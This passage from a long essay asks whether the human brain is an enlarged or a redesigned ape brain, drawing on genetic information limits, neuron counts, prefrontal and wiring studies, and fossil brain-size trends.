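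Biologists have challenged both Haldane's 10%, which was a guess, and his method, which counts separate deaths for each variant. In the late 1960s John Maynard Smith and others pointed out that one death can help many variants spread. If there is food for only half the young, those with the worst combinations of genes will tend to starve, and each death removes many inferior variants together. Fewer deaths are also needed when a variant starts out common. If a tenth of the population already carries it, perhaps because it used to be neutral, the deaths required total 2.3 times the population instead of nine times.

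Sex loosens the limit further. The physicist David MacKay modelled a population in which fitness depends on the number of good letters in the genome and only the fitter half survive. Without sex, the population gains about one bit per generation. With sex, which combines good letters from different parents, the gain can approach the square root of the genome's length, so one bit per generation is not a universal limit. Apes are still unlikely to gain thousands of bits per generation, because real fitness isn't a simple count of good letters and most sites in the genome don't vary at any one time.

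Researchers disagree even about what to measure. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) argues that a question with only two possible answers can yield at most one bit. By that reasoning, it is odd to credit selection with 13 bits for choosing between two variants just because one started out rare.

Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik proved a more general result in 2022. They measured information by how far selection moves a population from what mutation and chance alone would produce, and showed that the rate of gain can't exceed the population size times the cost of selection, for any pattern of mutation, recombination and selection. For a population of 10,000 and a cost of 10%, the limit is roughly 1,000 bits per generation, which would allow more than 30 megabytes on the human line. That is more than the full list of single-letter changes contains,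 so the limit doesn't rule anything out here.

Actual gains could be far below that ceiling. The ceiling also applies to information in the whole population's gene frequencies, and any one genome may contain much less of it. Another result from the same work suggests that small effects are more important than they seem. Keeping one particular letter in place at one site takes a lot of selection, but storing one bit of information across many sites, each only slightly favoured, takes much less. The earlier calculation for brain size, in which thousands of variants each had almost no effect, is an example of information spread across many sites.

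Haldane's limit is probably too low. If selection favoured even one in twenty of the roughly 20,000 protein changes, those 1,000 changes alone would exceed his limit of 870. A reasonable guess is that selection added a few tens of kilobytes, though a few hundred would not be surprising. Either amount is small compared with the 60 to 80 megabytes of functional DNA.

### What particular changes do

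Researchers have also looked for the individual changes that matter to the brain. One approach is to find DNA that hardly changed for hundreds of millions of years and then changed quickly in humans. Geneticists call these stretches human accelerated regions and have catalogued about 3,000. The most extreme one, which Katherine Pollard and colleagues described in 2006, is 118 letters long. Chimpanzees differ from chickens at two of those letters and from humans at 18.

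Most accelerated regions contain no protein-coding genes, and many act as switches for nearby genes. Speed alone doesn't prove that selection favoured the changes, since some regions mutate faster than others. Which regions count as accelerated also depends on the genomes compared. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans*, a 2025 study, aligned eight copies of the human genome with 12 from other apes to avoid mistaking positions where people differ from one another for changes shared by all humans. The human copies came from people of mainly European, Ashkenazi and Han Chinese ancestry. Genetic variation is greatest in Africa, so adding African genomes might rule out more of these positions.

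Two experiments published in 2025 tested what some of these regions do. Xiekui Cui, Yin Shen and colleagues grew neurons from human and chimpanzee stem cells, then switched off 20 accelerated regions, or their chimpanzee counterparts, to see which genes changed in activity. Several regions affected different genes in the two species, or affected the same genes differently. The team also edited individual DNA letters. One human variant raised the activity of the gene SOCS2 and made human neurons grow more of the projections that connect them to other cells.

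Debra Silver's team at Duke University studied HARE5, a DNA switch that controls a gene involved in brain growth. Mice that received the human version grew a cortex around 6.5% larger, with more neurons. In human and chimpanzee cells, the team traced the human version's greater strength to four single-letter changes. Listing those four changes takes about 17 bytes.

Duplicated genes are the other main source of candidates. Yoo and colleagues found just over 1,000 genes that other apes have gained, duplicated or lost compared with humans. They mention three human-specific genes or gene families that earlier work had linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex. Other teams have studied all three in animals or in cortex-like tissue grown from stem cells.

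| Gene | Where researchers tested it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ARHGAP11B | Embryos of mice and marmosets; tissue from chimpanzee and human cells | More of the cells that produce neurons; a larger, more folded cortex in marmosets |
| NOTCH2NL | Tissue from mouse and human cells | Adding it delayed the point at which dividing cells turn into neurons; deleting it brought that point forward |
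| SRGAP2C | Mice | Neurons matured more slowly and formed more connections; the mice learned a touch-based task better |

The gene ARHGAP11B is the best example of a tiny edit with a visible effect. It began as a partial copy of an older gene about 5 million years ago. The copy did little for brain growth until one letter changed from C to G, which altered how cells cut and join the gene's RNA and gave the protein a new ending. When researchers tested a version without that change, it did not multiply the cells that produce neurons. Specifying the whole edit, including the duplication, takes roughly 100 bits.

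The experiments with chimpanzee and human tissue make a stronger case than those with mice. Adding ARHGAP11B to chimpanzee tissue increased the number of neuron-producing cells, and blocking it in human tissue reduced the number to about the chimpanzee level. But tissue grown in a dish for a few weeks can't show how a person with the ape version would think. Researchers also often make cells produce far more of a protein than they normally would, which can exaggerate its effect. Only the SRGAP2C result in the table involves learning. The others concern how many neurons a brain makes. Making more neurons could matter a great deal for intelligence or mostly just make the brain bigger.

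### What follows from a short description

The genetic evidence supports Yudkowsky's claim that evolution added little to the ape brain, if "little" refers to the amount of information needed to describe the additions. Hallquist's objections are to other conclusions Yudkowsky drew from the genome's small size, in particular his guess that the brain embodies about 1,000 deep mathematical insights into intelligence.

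Hallquist doubted that a compact design must be insightful. If Microsoft had to squeeze Windows into a tenth of the space, its programmers would find ways to make each piece of code do several jobs, but most of those tricks wouldn't help them build a better operating system. Some readers disagreed. One described an experimental system in which a single small graphics program draws everything from letters to windows, so rotating a window takes only two extra lines of code. Its designers had made it more flexible by making it smaller. Since software can become compact in either way, we can't tell from compactness alone whether evolution found general principles or just clever shortcuts.

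Hallquist also thought that Yudkowsky had underrated the brain's complexity when he counted 52 main areas on each side and remarked that they didn't look all that complicated. Damage to one region can leave a patient able to describe a glove in detail but unable to recognise it, and damage to another can cause fluent but meaningless speech. Where researchers understand the wiring, it is often specialised. For example, the brain locates a sound by comparing when the sound reaches each ear, using nerve fibres of different lengths to delay the signals. Hallquist inferred that the regions nobody understands yet are probably intricate too. This is a fair warning about the finished brain, but the wiring rules still have to fit in the genome unless they come from somewhere else.

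His most important objection is that much of the brain's structure comes from outside the genome. An adult brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing a single bit about each would take more than 12 terabytes, about 17,000 times the size of the genome. The genome is therefore too small to specify each connection. It sets up rules for growth and learning, and experience supplies a huge amount of the detail.

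Several readers replied that this matters less if the question is how hard it is to build a mind that learns. A newborn can already learn despite having had very little experience, so that ability must come mostly from the genome and the conditions in the womb. An engineer could also let a machine learn from an environment much like a child's. The readers are right, because the genome's size roughly limits how much has to be in place before learning starts, even though it doesn't limit what an adult brain contains.

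DNA does nothing without an egg cell to read it. Human and chimpanzee eggs are probably similar enough that the egg adds little to the difference between the species, but the estimate of a few tens of kilobytes applies only if you start with an ape. Changing C to G in ARHGAP11B works because the cell can already process RNA, build proteins and grow a cortex in layers. Similarly, changing one number in a large program can make it run a calculation a thousand times instead of ten, but the number is useless without the program. An engineer starting from nothing would need some replacement for the ape, and we can't estimate from the human–chimpanzee comparison how hard that would be to build.

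A short edit may also be hard to find, though there has been ample time for every one-letter improvement to arise. With the mutation rate that Yoo and colleagues use, a child carries about 75 new mutations, so a generation of 10,000 people produces 750,000. The genome has 9 billion possible single-letter changes, so each would turn up about once every 12,000 generations, or about 22 times since the split. A change with a 3% advantage spreads through the population about one time in 17, so any single-letter change that useful had a better than even chance of spreading since the split.

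Suppose an improvement requires two particular DNA letters to change, and either change is useless without the other. Specifying the pair takes 66 bits, or about eight bytes. Both mutations would take around 3 trillion generations to occur in the same child. One of them can spread by luck first, which shortens the wait to roughly 100 million generations, still several hundred times as long as the human line has existed.

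The wait would be short if many different pairs of edits had the same benefit. With a million such pairs, one would start to spread about every hundred generations. How hard it is to find an improvement therefore depends on how many of the possible edits would have worked, but the genomes show only the edits that happened.

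## Whether the human brain is an enlarged ape brain or a redesigned one

Several of the genetic changes described above make a growing brain produce more neurons, and at least one makes neurons form more connections. If the extra neurons account for most of the difference between human and ape minds, then adding hardware without changing the design much can greatly increase intelligence. If changes in wiring account for most of it, extra hardware would have helped little until a better design evolved, and engineers might also need a better design before adding hardware helps much.

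A brain can hardly grow without some rewiring. If the number of neurons rises 2.5-fold, each neuron needs 2.5 times as many connections to stay linked to the same fraction of the others. Connections take up space, so neurons in larger brains tend to be linked to a smaller fraction of the others. To show that evolution redesigned the human brain, we therefore need to find differences that enlarging an ape brain would not produce by itself.

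### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has made the strongest case that the human brain is an enlarged ape brain. Researchers used to compare brains mainly by weight or volume, which is a fair guide to the number of neurons only if all brains pack them equally tightly. *All brains are made of this* describes a method she developed with Roberto Lent to count the cells directly. Researchers break up preserved tissue in a detergent solution, which bursts the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, then calculate the total from a small sample. If half a litre of liquid contains 100 nuclei per microlitre, the tissue had 50 million cells. A stain then shows which nuclei came from neurons.

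The results agree well with those of stereology, a slower method in which researchers count cells in small samples of thin slices. But dissolving a brain destroys its connections, so the counts contain no information about wiring.

Herculano-Houzel's team found that the relationship between brain mass and number of neurons differs among groups of mammals. A rodent species with ten times as many neurons as another has a brain about 35 times heavier, partly because its neurons are bigger, while the same difference between primate species makes the brain only about 11 times heavier. At the rodent rate, a brain with as many neurons as ours would weigh more than 30 kilograms.

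Humans fit the primate rule relating brain mass to number of neurons quite well. It predicts 93 billion neurons for a brain of 1.5 kilograms, and counts in the brains of four men averaged about 86 billion. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain also has the volume of grey and white matter expected for its number of cortical neurons. (Grey matter contains the bodies of neurons, and white matter the long fibres that link them.) Humans stand out for their total number of cortical neurons. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* gives 16 billion for humans, 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion for chimpanzees. So the human cortex has about 2.5 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, in a brain 3.4 times the volume.

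The fit is looser for the cortex alone. In a 2009 review, Herculano-Houzel calculated that a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms should have about 25 billion cortical neurons, over 50% more than we have. Extra neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, make up part of the shortfall. A point that is off by a third can still look close to the line on a graph that runs from tiny monkeys to humans.

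The rule also covers only how much brain a given number of neurons takes up. Two brains that follow it could still work very differently, just as two computers with the same number of chips per kilogram can run very different software.

Breeding experiments come closer to testing whether brain size itself improves thinking. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) examined guppies from lines bred for larger or smaller brains. The lines differed by more than 15% in brain mass relative to body size, and the larger brains had proportionally more neurons. In earlier tests, large-brained females had also learned better. This suggests that selecting for brain size can also improve ability within a few generations, although the breeding may have changed other traits too.

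Bird brains lack the layered cortex of mammals, so comparing birds with primates helps test how much brain design matters to intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked people to rate the intelligence of bird and primate behaviour. The raters did not judge either group more intelligent overall. Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* takes this as a sign that the number of neurons matters much more than their arrangement. But some of the study's other results were mixed, and people's impressions of animal behaviour are a rough measure of intelligence.

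### Elephants and whales

An African elephant's brain is about three times the size of ours. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in one elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps because an elephant needs very fine control of its trunk. Only about 5.6 billion were in the cortex, roughly a third of the number in the human cortex.

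The elephant contradicts the idea that total neurons determine intelligence, but is consistent with the idea that cortical neurons do. There are good reasons to care more about the cortex, since much of reasoning and planning happens there. Still, choosing which neurons to count after seeing the elephant's brain makes the theory easier to defend.

Herculano-Houzel's team counted neurons in pigs, antelopes and a giraffe, which are relatives of whales, and predicted that whales would have fewer cortical neurons than people. But in 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues used stereology to estimate that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, compared with roughly 20 billion in humans by similar methods. If the pilot whale estimate is right, the prediction was wrong.

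Pilot whales may be cleverer than their lack of technology suggests, since an animal with flippers can't make tools or light fires. Alternatively, neuron counts may be a good guide to intelligence only among primates, because whales and primates have been evolving separately for about 90 million years and their cortexes are built differently. The second explanation is reasonable, but it implies that design can matter as much as the number of neurons. It doesn't settle whether humans and chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated far more recently, share a design.

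### How much the prefrontal cortex grew

Much of the debate over whether the human brain was redesigned has concerned the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that helps with planning, working memory and control of behaviour. If it grew much more than the rest of the brain, that would suggest a redesign. Researchers have reported conflicting findings on whether it did, often because they measured different things.

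The simplest measure of the prefrontal cortex is its absolute volume. Another is its share of the whole cortex. Researchers also plot its size against another measure, such as the size of the rest of the cortex, across many species and check whether humans lie above the trend line. These measures can give very different results without contradicting each other. For example, if a brain is 3.3 times larger and its prefrontal share is 1.2 times larger, its prefrontal volume is about four times larger.

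Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, measured the prefrontal cortex in scans of 60 people, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaque monkeys. They drew the region's boundary using earlier maps of cell layers in the cortex, helped by scans showing how much myelin (the fatty insulation around nerve fibres) each area contains.

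| Measure | Human | Chimpanzee | Human divided by chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical grey matter | 512 cm³ | 134 cm³ | 3.8 |
| Prefrontal grey matter | 105 cm³ | 23.2 cm³ | 4.5 |
| Prefrontal share of cortical grey matter | 21% | 17% | 1.2 |
| Primary visual area | 14.0 cm³ | 7.5 cm³ | 1.9 |
| White matter under the front of the cortex | 52.3 cm³ | 8.5 cm³ | 6.2 |
| Its share of all white matter | 12% | 7% | 1.7 |

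Katerina Semendeferi and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2002. They scanned 10 people, 15 great apes, four lesser apes and five monkeys, according to Scientific American's *Brain Study Casts Doubt on Theory of How Human Intelligence Evolved*. The frontal lobe took up about 38% of the cortex in humans and 35 to 38% in great apes, so it had grown roughly in proportion to the rest of the cortex.

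Both teams can be right, because the frontal lobe also includes areas that control movement. Donahue and colleagues found that the primary motor area takes up 6.0% of a chimpanzee's cortex and only 2.2% of a human's. That loss of nearly four percentage points roughly cancels the gain of just over three in the prefrontal share, so the frontal lobe could keep about the same share while more of it went to planning and less to movement.

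Neuron counts seem to contradict the scans too. In *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016), Gabi and colleagues found that the prefrontal region has about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. They examined one hemisphere from each of eight species and treated everything in front of the forward bend of the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, as prefrontal. Donahue and colleagues showed that this boundary leaves out part of the prefrontal region in every species, and the largest part in humans. When they applied it to their own data, the prefrontal share of grey matter was 15% in humans and 14% in chimpanzees.

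Neuron density is part of the explanation, along with the choice of landmark. The human prefrontal cortex has about 34,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, against 60,000 in a chimpanzee's, according to CARTA's *Cortical Neuron Density, Synapse-to-Neuron Ratio*. At those densities, a region 4.5 times as large has about 2.5 times as many neurons, which is also the ratio for the cortex as a whole. So the prefrontal cortex could take up a larger share of the cortex's volume while keeping the same share of its neurons. The densities come from a few brains, and one part of the region may not represent the rest.

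The extra space may matter in itself, in a way that a count of neurons would miss. Semendeferi and colleagues (2011) point out in *Spatial organization of neurons* that wider spacing leaves more room for connections between neurons. Donahue and colleagues add that neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys and apes have more branches and contact points than those in sensory areas.

The most technical disagreement is about how large a prefrontal cortex we should expect a primate like us to have. Robert Barton and Chris Venditti (2013) examined five sets of measurements and concluded that human frontal lobes are no larger than expected from the size of other brain areas, and that their relative size did not change at an unusual rate in the human lineage. Passingham and Smaers (2014), in *Is the Prefrontal Cortex Especially Enlarged in the Human Brain?*, compared the prefrontal cortex with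 the primary visual cortex and other areas, and found it larger than expected in humans, even when they included great apes in the comparison. They also found that the chimpanzee's prefrontal cortex is larger than expected for a monkey with a similar-sized cortex.

The measurements by Donahue and colleagues show how much depends on the baseline. Suppose the trend from macaque to chimpanzee had simply continued to humans:

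expected human size = chimpanzee size × (growth of the baseline)^k

Here *k* is the slope of the trend. With the whole cortex as the baseline, *k* is 1.22 and the formula predicts about 120 cm³ of prefrontal grey matter in humans. With the primary visual area as the baseline, *k* is 2.03 and the formula predicts about 82 cm³. The actual volume is 105 cm³, which is less than the first prediction and more than the second. Each trend is drawn through only two points, and any two points lie on a line, so this can't show whether humans are exceptional. Donahue and colleagues declined to judge that from only three species.

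The choice of baseline affects whether the human prefrontal region looks unusually large. Comparing it with the whole cortex can hide unusual growth, because the cortex includes other areas that also grew a great deal. The visual area grows slowly from monkeys to humans, so almost any area that does more complex work looks enlarged next to it. But if a region takes up a growing share in every larger-brained primate, its larger share in humans may result from a growth pattern shared with other primates, and would then be evidence of a larger brain rather than a redesigned one.

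The evidence better supports a 4.5-fold difference in prefrontal grey matter between humans and chimpanzees than the sixfold difference that some accounts give for the prefrontal cortex. There are several ways to arrive at six. The white matter in the table differs about sixfold. In measurements published by SOCR, a statistics teaching resource, the human region is 6.2 times the size of a bonobo's, counting grey and white matter together. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review, recounts that Korbinian Brodmann estimated in the early twentieth century that the region covered 29% of the human cortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. Multiplying the ratio of those percentages by the 3.4-fold difference in brain volume gives 5.8.

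### Which areas connect to which

Of the measurements in the table, those of white matter look least like simple enlargement. Across the whole brain, the ratio of white to grey matter is nearly the same in humans (0.87) and chimpanzees (0.89). In front of the bend in the corpus callosum, however, it is 0.68 in humans and 0.46 in chimpanzees. Some human fibres there may be thicker or more branched, or more of them may arrive from distant areas.

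Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025) compared such links across the whole cortex in *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*. They used scans of 30 people, 23 chimpanzees and eight macaques to infer the direction of nerve fibres from how water moves along them. They identified the same 18 large bundles of fibres in all three species, then estimated how strongly each point on the cortex was connected to each bundle.

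This gives every point a profile of 18 numbers. For each point in the human brain, the team searched the entire chimpanzee cortex for the point with the most similar profile, then measured how much the two profiles differed. An area that had only grown or moved would still have a good match. A poor match suggests the area's connections changed.

The human area with the poorest match in chimpanzees and macaques was the middle of the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. In humans, this area has strong links to the arcuate fascicle, a bundle of nerve fibres that curves round to the frontal lobe and is important for language. Even the best-matching areas in the other two species had little connection to this bundle. The area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet also differed, especially on the right. People use it when they think about what others believe, and in humans a bundle that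 carries visual information reaches it. Part of the upper frontal cortex also had stronger links to the parietal lobe in humans than in either of the other species.

The lower frontal cortex followed another pattern, with the arcuate fascicle reaching it strongly in humans, to some extent in chimpanzees, and not at all in macaques. Bryant and colleagues infer that the frontal connections began to change in the ancestors we share with chimpanzees, and that the temporal ones changed later, in the human line. They argue against treating the prefrontal cortex as the main source of what is special about human minds.

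Earlier studies fit this account. *Longitudinal connections and the organization of the temporal cortex* found that humans and great apes share an enlarged set of white matter bundles between the back of the brain and the temporal lobe, but that bundles from the upper side of the brain spread into the temporal lobe only in humans. *Concurrent analysis of white matter bundles and grey matter networks* found that the chimpanzee's white matter is otherwise organised much like ours. So the human brain looks like an ape brain in which a few long connections extend into new areas.

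Researchers inferred the fibres from the movement of water, a method that can miss real connections or suggest false ones, and the results depend on the landmarks they chose for each bundle. All the chimpanzees were female. The chimpanzee scans also had lower resolution than the human ones, which might make a thin bundle seem to end too soon. But the macaque scans had the highest resolution and showed the least arcuate connection in the lower frontal cortex, so resolution probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

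The increase in size could still have caused some of the rewiring. Developing nerve fibres compete for places to connect, so an area that grows more than its neighbours may send fibres into regions that other areas used to connect to. An experiment that enlarged a chimpanzee's brain and changed nothing else would settle the question, but it would be unethical.

Comparisons between humans and monkeys suggest that evolution can change the brain's wiring separately from its size. Some indirect evidence comes from marmosets, which are small South American monkeys. *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans* reports that the link between the arcuate fasciculus and one part of the lower frontal cortex is weak in macaques, stronger in marmosets and strongest in humans. A marmoset's brain is less than a tenth the size of a macaque's, so this link doesn't simply get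 stronger as brains get bigger. *Whole brain comparative anatomy using connectivity blueprints* compared humans with macaques and found that the areas whose connections had changed most overlapped only partly with those that had expanded most.

### Brain size and test scores among people

Living people all share roughly the same brain design, so comparing them should show the effect of size alone. In 2022, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined results from more than 26,000 people and found that most reasonable methods gave a correlation between brain volume and intelligence test scores in the mid-0.20s. Yudkowsky's 2013 figure of 0.3 is a little high. At a correlation of 0.25, brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores, compared with 9% at 0.3.

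Comparing siblings removes much of the distortion from childhood nutrition, because they usually grow up in the same home. James Lee and colleagues did so in 2019 with data from about 1,000 people and found a correlation of 0.18, after allowing for errors in measurement. Size probably has some effect of its own, then, but a small one. Men's brains are also about a tenth larger than women's on average, yet their average scores are nearly the same. (Test designers often leave out questions that strongly favour one sex, so this comparison is weaker than it looks.)

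By a rough calculation, this effect would explain little of the gap between the species. A human brain is about 12 standard deviations larger than a chimpanzee's, by the measure used earlier. If each standard deviation of size raises scores by 0.18 of a standard deviation, the whole difference in size would raise them by 2.2 standard deviations, or about 32 IQ points. A person who scores 32 points below average can usually hold a conversation and do a job.

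The calculation extends a trend far beyond the brains in which it was measured. Brain size might matter much more below some threshold, and an IQ scale based on human scores may be meaningless for apes. With those cautions, the result favours Yudkowsky's view that most of the difference lies in how the brain works.

In 1967 the linguist Eric Lenneberg described people with a rare form of dwarfism whose brains weighed around 400 grams, about as much as a chimpanzee's. He reported that all of them learned some language and that most spoke at least as well as a five-year-old. If he was right, a brain that develops according to a human plan doesn't have to be large to learn to talk. But the reports are old, and nobody counted the neurons, which could have been smaller and more tightly packed than usual.

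### Small-brained hominins

*Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago. It stood a little over a metre tall and had a brain of roughly 420 cubic centimetres, about the size of a chimpanzee's. Some researchers argued at first that the best-preserved skeleton belonged to a modern human with a growth disorder. Most now accept that it was a separate species, partly because teams have found remains of other small individuals, including much older ones elsewhere on the island.

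The stone tools that archaeologists found alongside the bones are mostly simple flakes, which untrained people can also make, though they are often cited as proof that a small brain can support human-like abilities. Early reports also said the species used fire, but later work dated the clearest traces of fire in the cave to after the species had disappeared, when modern humans had probably arrived.

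Researchers disagree about the ancestry of *Homo floresiensis*, and therefore about how much its brain shrank. If it descended from *Homo erectus* and became smaller on Flores, its brain lost about half its volume, and its lineage still made tools. If it descended from an earlier hominin with a smaller brain, its brain shrank much less.

Schoenemann argues in *The Human Brain Evolving* that a difference in brain size can affect behaviour even if it goes with a difference in body size, because the smaller-brained animal still has less brain to think with. This is a reason not to discount the small brain because the body was small too, as some people do.

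*Homo naledi*, from the Rising Star caves in South Africa, could be a better test. It lived between about 335,000 and 236,000 years ago and had a brain of roughly 460 to 610 cubic centimetres, less than half the size of other hominins' brains at the time. In 2018 Ralph Holloway and colleagues studied the marks the brain left inside the skulls. They concluded that the frontal lobes had a human-like shape, although such marks show only the brain's outer surface.

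In 2023 Lee Berger's team claimed that *Homo naledi* had buried its dead and engraved the cave walls. Several reviewers judged the evidence inadequate, and other archaeologists argued that the bodies could have reached the chambers in other ways and that nobody had shown who made the marks or when. Apart from those claims, very little is known about how the species behaved, because no stone tools clearly belong with its bones. A tool that *Homo naledi* certainly made, and that was too complex for an untrained person to make, would be much stronger evidence that a brain's design can make up for its small size.

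## Whether the fossil record shows difficulty rising or falling

Fossil skulls can be dated, so they can show how fast brains changed, whereas living apes and people show only the result so far. Researchers estimate brain size from cranial capacity, the volume inside the skull.

Yudkowsky thinks that hominins' throats, tools and campfires, and a published graph of their brain sizes, all suggest that evolution's progress on brains was steady or sped up a little.

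Tools and campfires are poor evidence of whether the difficulty rose or fell, because older traces have had longer to disappear. They would seem to become more common towards the present even if hominins' behaviour had never changed. Skulls disappear too, but the ones that survive keep their size.

### Cubic centimetres or percentages

Brain volume was roughly 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus* 3.2 million years ago, 800 in early *Homo erectus* 1.8 million years ago, and 1,350 in *Homo sapiens* 200,000 years ago.

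| Growth per million years | 3.2 to 1.8 million years ago | 1.8 to 0.2 million years ago |
|---|---|---|
| In cubic centimetres | 250 | 344 |
| In percentages | 41% | 33% |
| In the square root of brain size | 5.1 | 5.3 |

The percentages are logarithmic rates:

growth rate = ln(final size / initial size) / time

The percentage rates compound continuously, so a brain growing at 41% per million years is 51% larger after a million years. Growth sped up when measured in cubic centimetres, slowed down when measured in percentages, and hardly changed on the square-root scale.

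There is a good reason to measure the effect of selection on brain size in percentages. If brain size varied by the same percentage in earlier hominins as in living people, selection of the same strength would have added twice as many cubic centimetres to a brain twice the size, so constant selection would have produced a constant percentage rate of growth.

Percentages may still be the wrong scale for ability. Nobody knows whether an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain added as much ability in a large-brained hominin as in a small-brained one, or whether an extra 10% did. Better wiring could also have improved thinking without changing skull size.

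The result also depends heavily on the middle value. Lowering it from 800 to 750 cubic centimetres makes the two percentage rates equal. With a value below 750, growth sped up on both scales, and with one above 870, it slowed down on both. Archaeologists at Dmanisi in Georgia have found five skulls about 1.8 million years old, all with brain volumes below 800 cubic centimetres and one with a volume of only about 550. If 650 is a fairer middle value, percentage growth rose from 26% to 46%.

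### What larger samples show

Three values are too few to settle the matter, so researchers have fitted models to much larger collections of skulls. *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (Du, Zipkin and colleagues, 2018) compared six models using skulls from roughly 3.2 to 0.5 million years ago. The models included random change, no change, a long pause followed by growth, and steady growth, which fitted best by far. The team used the logarithm of brain size, so "steady" means growth by a constant average percentage, and growth in cubic centimetres would have sped up. None of the models let the percentage rate rise gradually, so the result doesn't rule out that it did.

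The average brain size of all hominins can rise without any species evolving a larger brain, if the small-brained species die out. Du and colleagues estimated that growth within lineages produced 88% of the increase if the fossils belong to a few species, and 64% if they belong to many. The rest came from the appearance of larger-brained *Homo* and the disappearance of *Australopithecus* and of *Paranthropus*, a heavy-jawed side branch. A graph of average brain size across all hominins therefore somewhat overstates growth within lineages.

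Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined data on 233 skulls from 14 earlier studies. He left out *Paranthropus* and the small-brained *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*. Brain size grew by an average of about 42% per million years, but unevenly. When he grouped the skulls into 100,000-year periods, he found little growth from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, clear growth until 1.5 million, little until 0.7 million, and clear growth again until about 10,000 years ago. The middle value in the example matters so much partly because brains were in the middle of a growth phase 1.8 million years ago.

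The phases partly depend on the length of the periods used to group the skulls. Gingerich could not distinguish the growth phases from random change when he used periods of 50,000 years, or the pauses from random change when he used periods of 200,000 years. He chose 100,000 years because researchers can date the skulls to roughly that precision.

There was probably enough genetic variation for brains to keep growing during the 800,000-year pause, so the pause doesn't show that better brains had become hard to find. Du and colleagues calculated that selection of the strength typically found in living species could enlarge brains by about 20% in 300,000 years, which would compound to 64% over the pause. They observed slower growth than this in every interval except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago, and concluded that selection for larger brains came in bursts too short to see in the fossils. So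 during the pauses, the benefits of larger brains probably didn't outweigh the drawbacks. Larger brains might have become worthwhile once hominins had better algorithms, but we can't tell from skulls how hard those algorithms were to find.

Hominin brain growth looks more like it accelerated when researchers allow for body size. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) measured how far hominin brains exceeded the size expected for their bodies. A model with accelerating growth fitted about 18 times better than one with a steady trend, after a penalty for its extra complexity. It was only about twice as good as a model in which change sped up without favouring larger brains.

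The most thorough analysis of this kind is by Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They used 285 skulls and ran each model 1,000 times, with different plausible family trees, dates, body weights and assignments of skulls to species. They found that brains grew relative to bodies within species, and grew faster in later species. *Australopithecus africanus* changed slowly, *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens* faster, and Neanderthals fastest. The team measured brain size on a logarithmic scale, so growth also sped up in percentage terms.

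The body weights are the weakest part of the data. 184 of the 285 skulls had no matching weight, so Püschel and colleagues drew each missing weight at random from plausible values for the species. Random weights would help hide any link between body and brain size within a species, so some of the growth in brain size could still reflect larger bodies. The team reran the analysis with other assumptions, including another way of filling in the missing weights, and got much the same results.

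Brain size can increase steadily while its increase relative to body size accelerates. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, hominins' brain and body sizes at first increased together, and brain size became more independent of body weight only in the last 500,000 years. Most of the skulls that Du and colleagues used are older than that.

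The hominin growth also continued a much older trend. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) analysed brain and body weights for 1,504 mammals. Among primates, brains grew on more than 80% of the branches of the family tree, while bodies grew on fewer than 65%. Relative brain size evolved 23 times faster on the branch leading to humans than the background rate for mammals. The method treats ordinary evolution as a random walk, in which the typical change rises with the square root of the rate, so the change on the human branch was about five times what we would expect on an ordinary branch of the same length.

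Venditti and colleagues also found that brain size rises less steeply with body size in larger mammals, even on a logarithmic scale. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) reports similar curves in data from 4,679 species in seven classes of animal. Studies that assume a straight line can therefore misjudge whether a brain is large for its body. The error is probably small among hominins, whose body weights cover a narrow range compared with those of all mammals.

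Yudkowsky's description of the graph is fairly accurate. These analyses differ on whether percentage growth was steady, uneven or accelerating, but none found a general slowdown before the last few hundred thousand years.

### Whether brains have stopped growing

Neanderthals and modern humans both had brains of roughly 1,350 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,499 cubic centimetres for people late in the last ice age, about 150 more than the usual figure for people today. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* cites work that found a decline in brain size of about 10% over the last 10,000 years.

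DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, argued that most of the decline was more recent. They analysed 987 skulls, from an ape that lived almost 10 million years ago to people of the last century, and concluded that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people could manage with smaller brains once complex societies could store and share knowledge, and compared this with the division of labour among ants.

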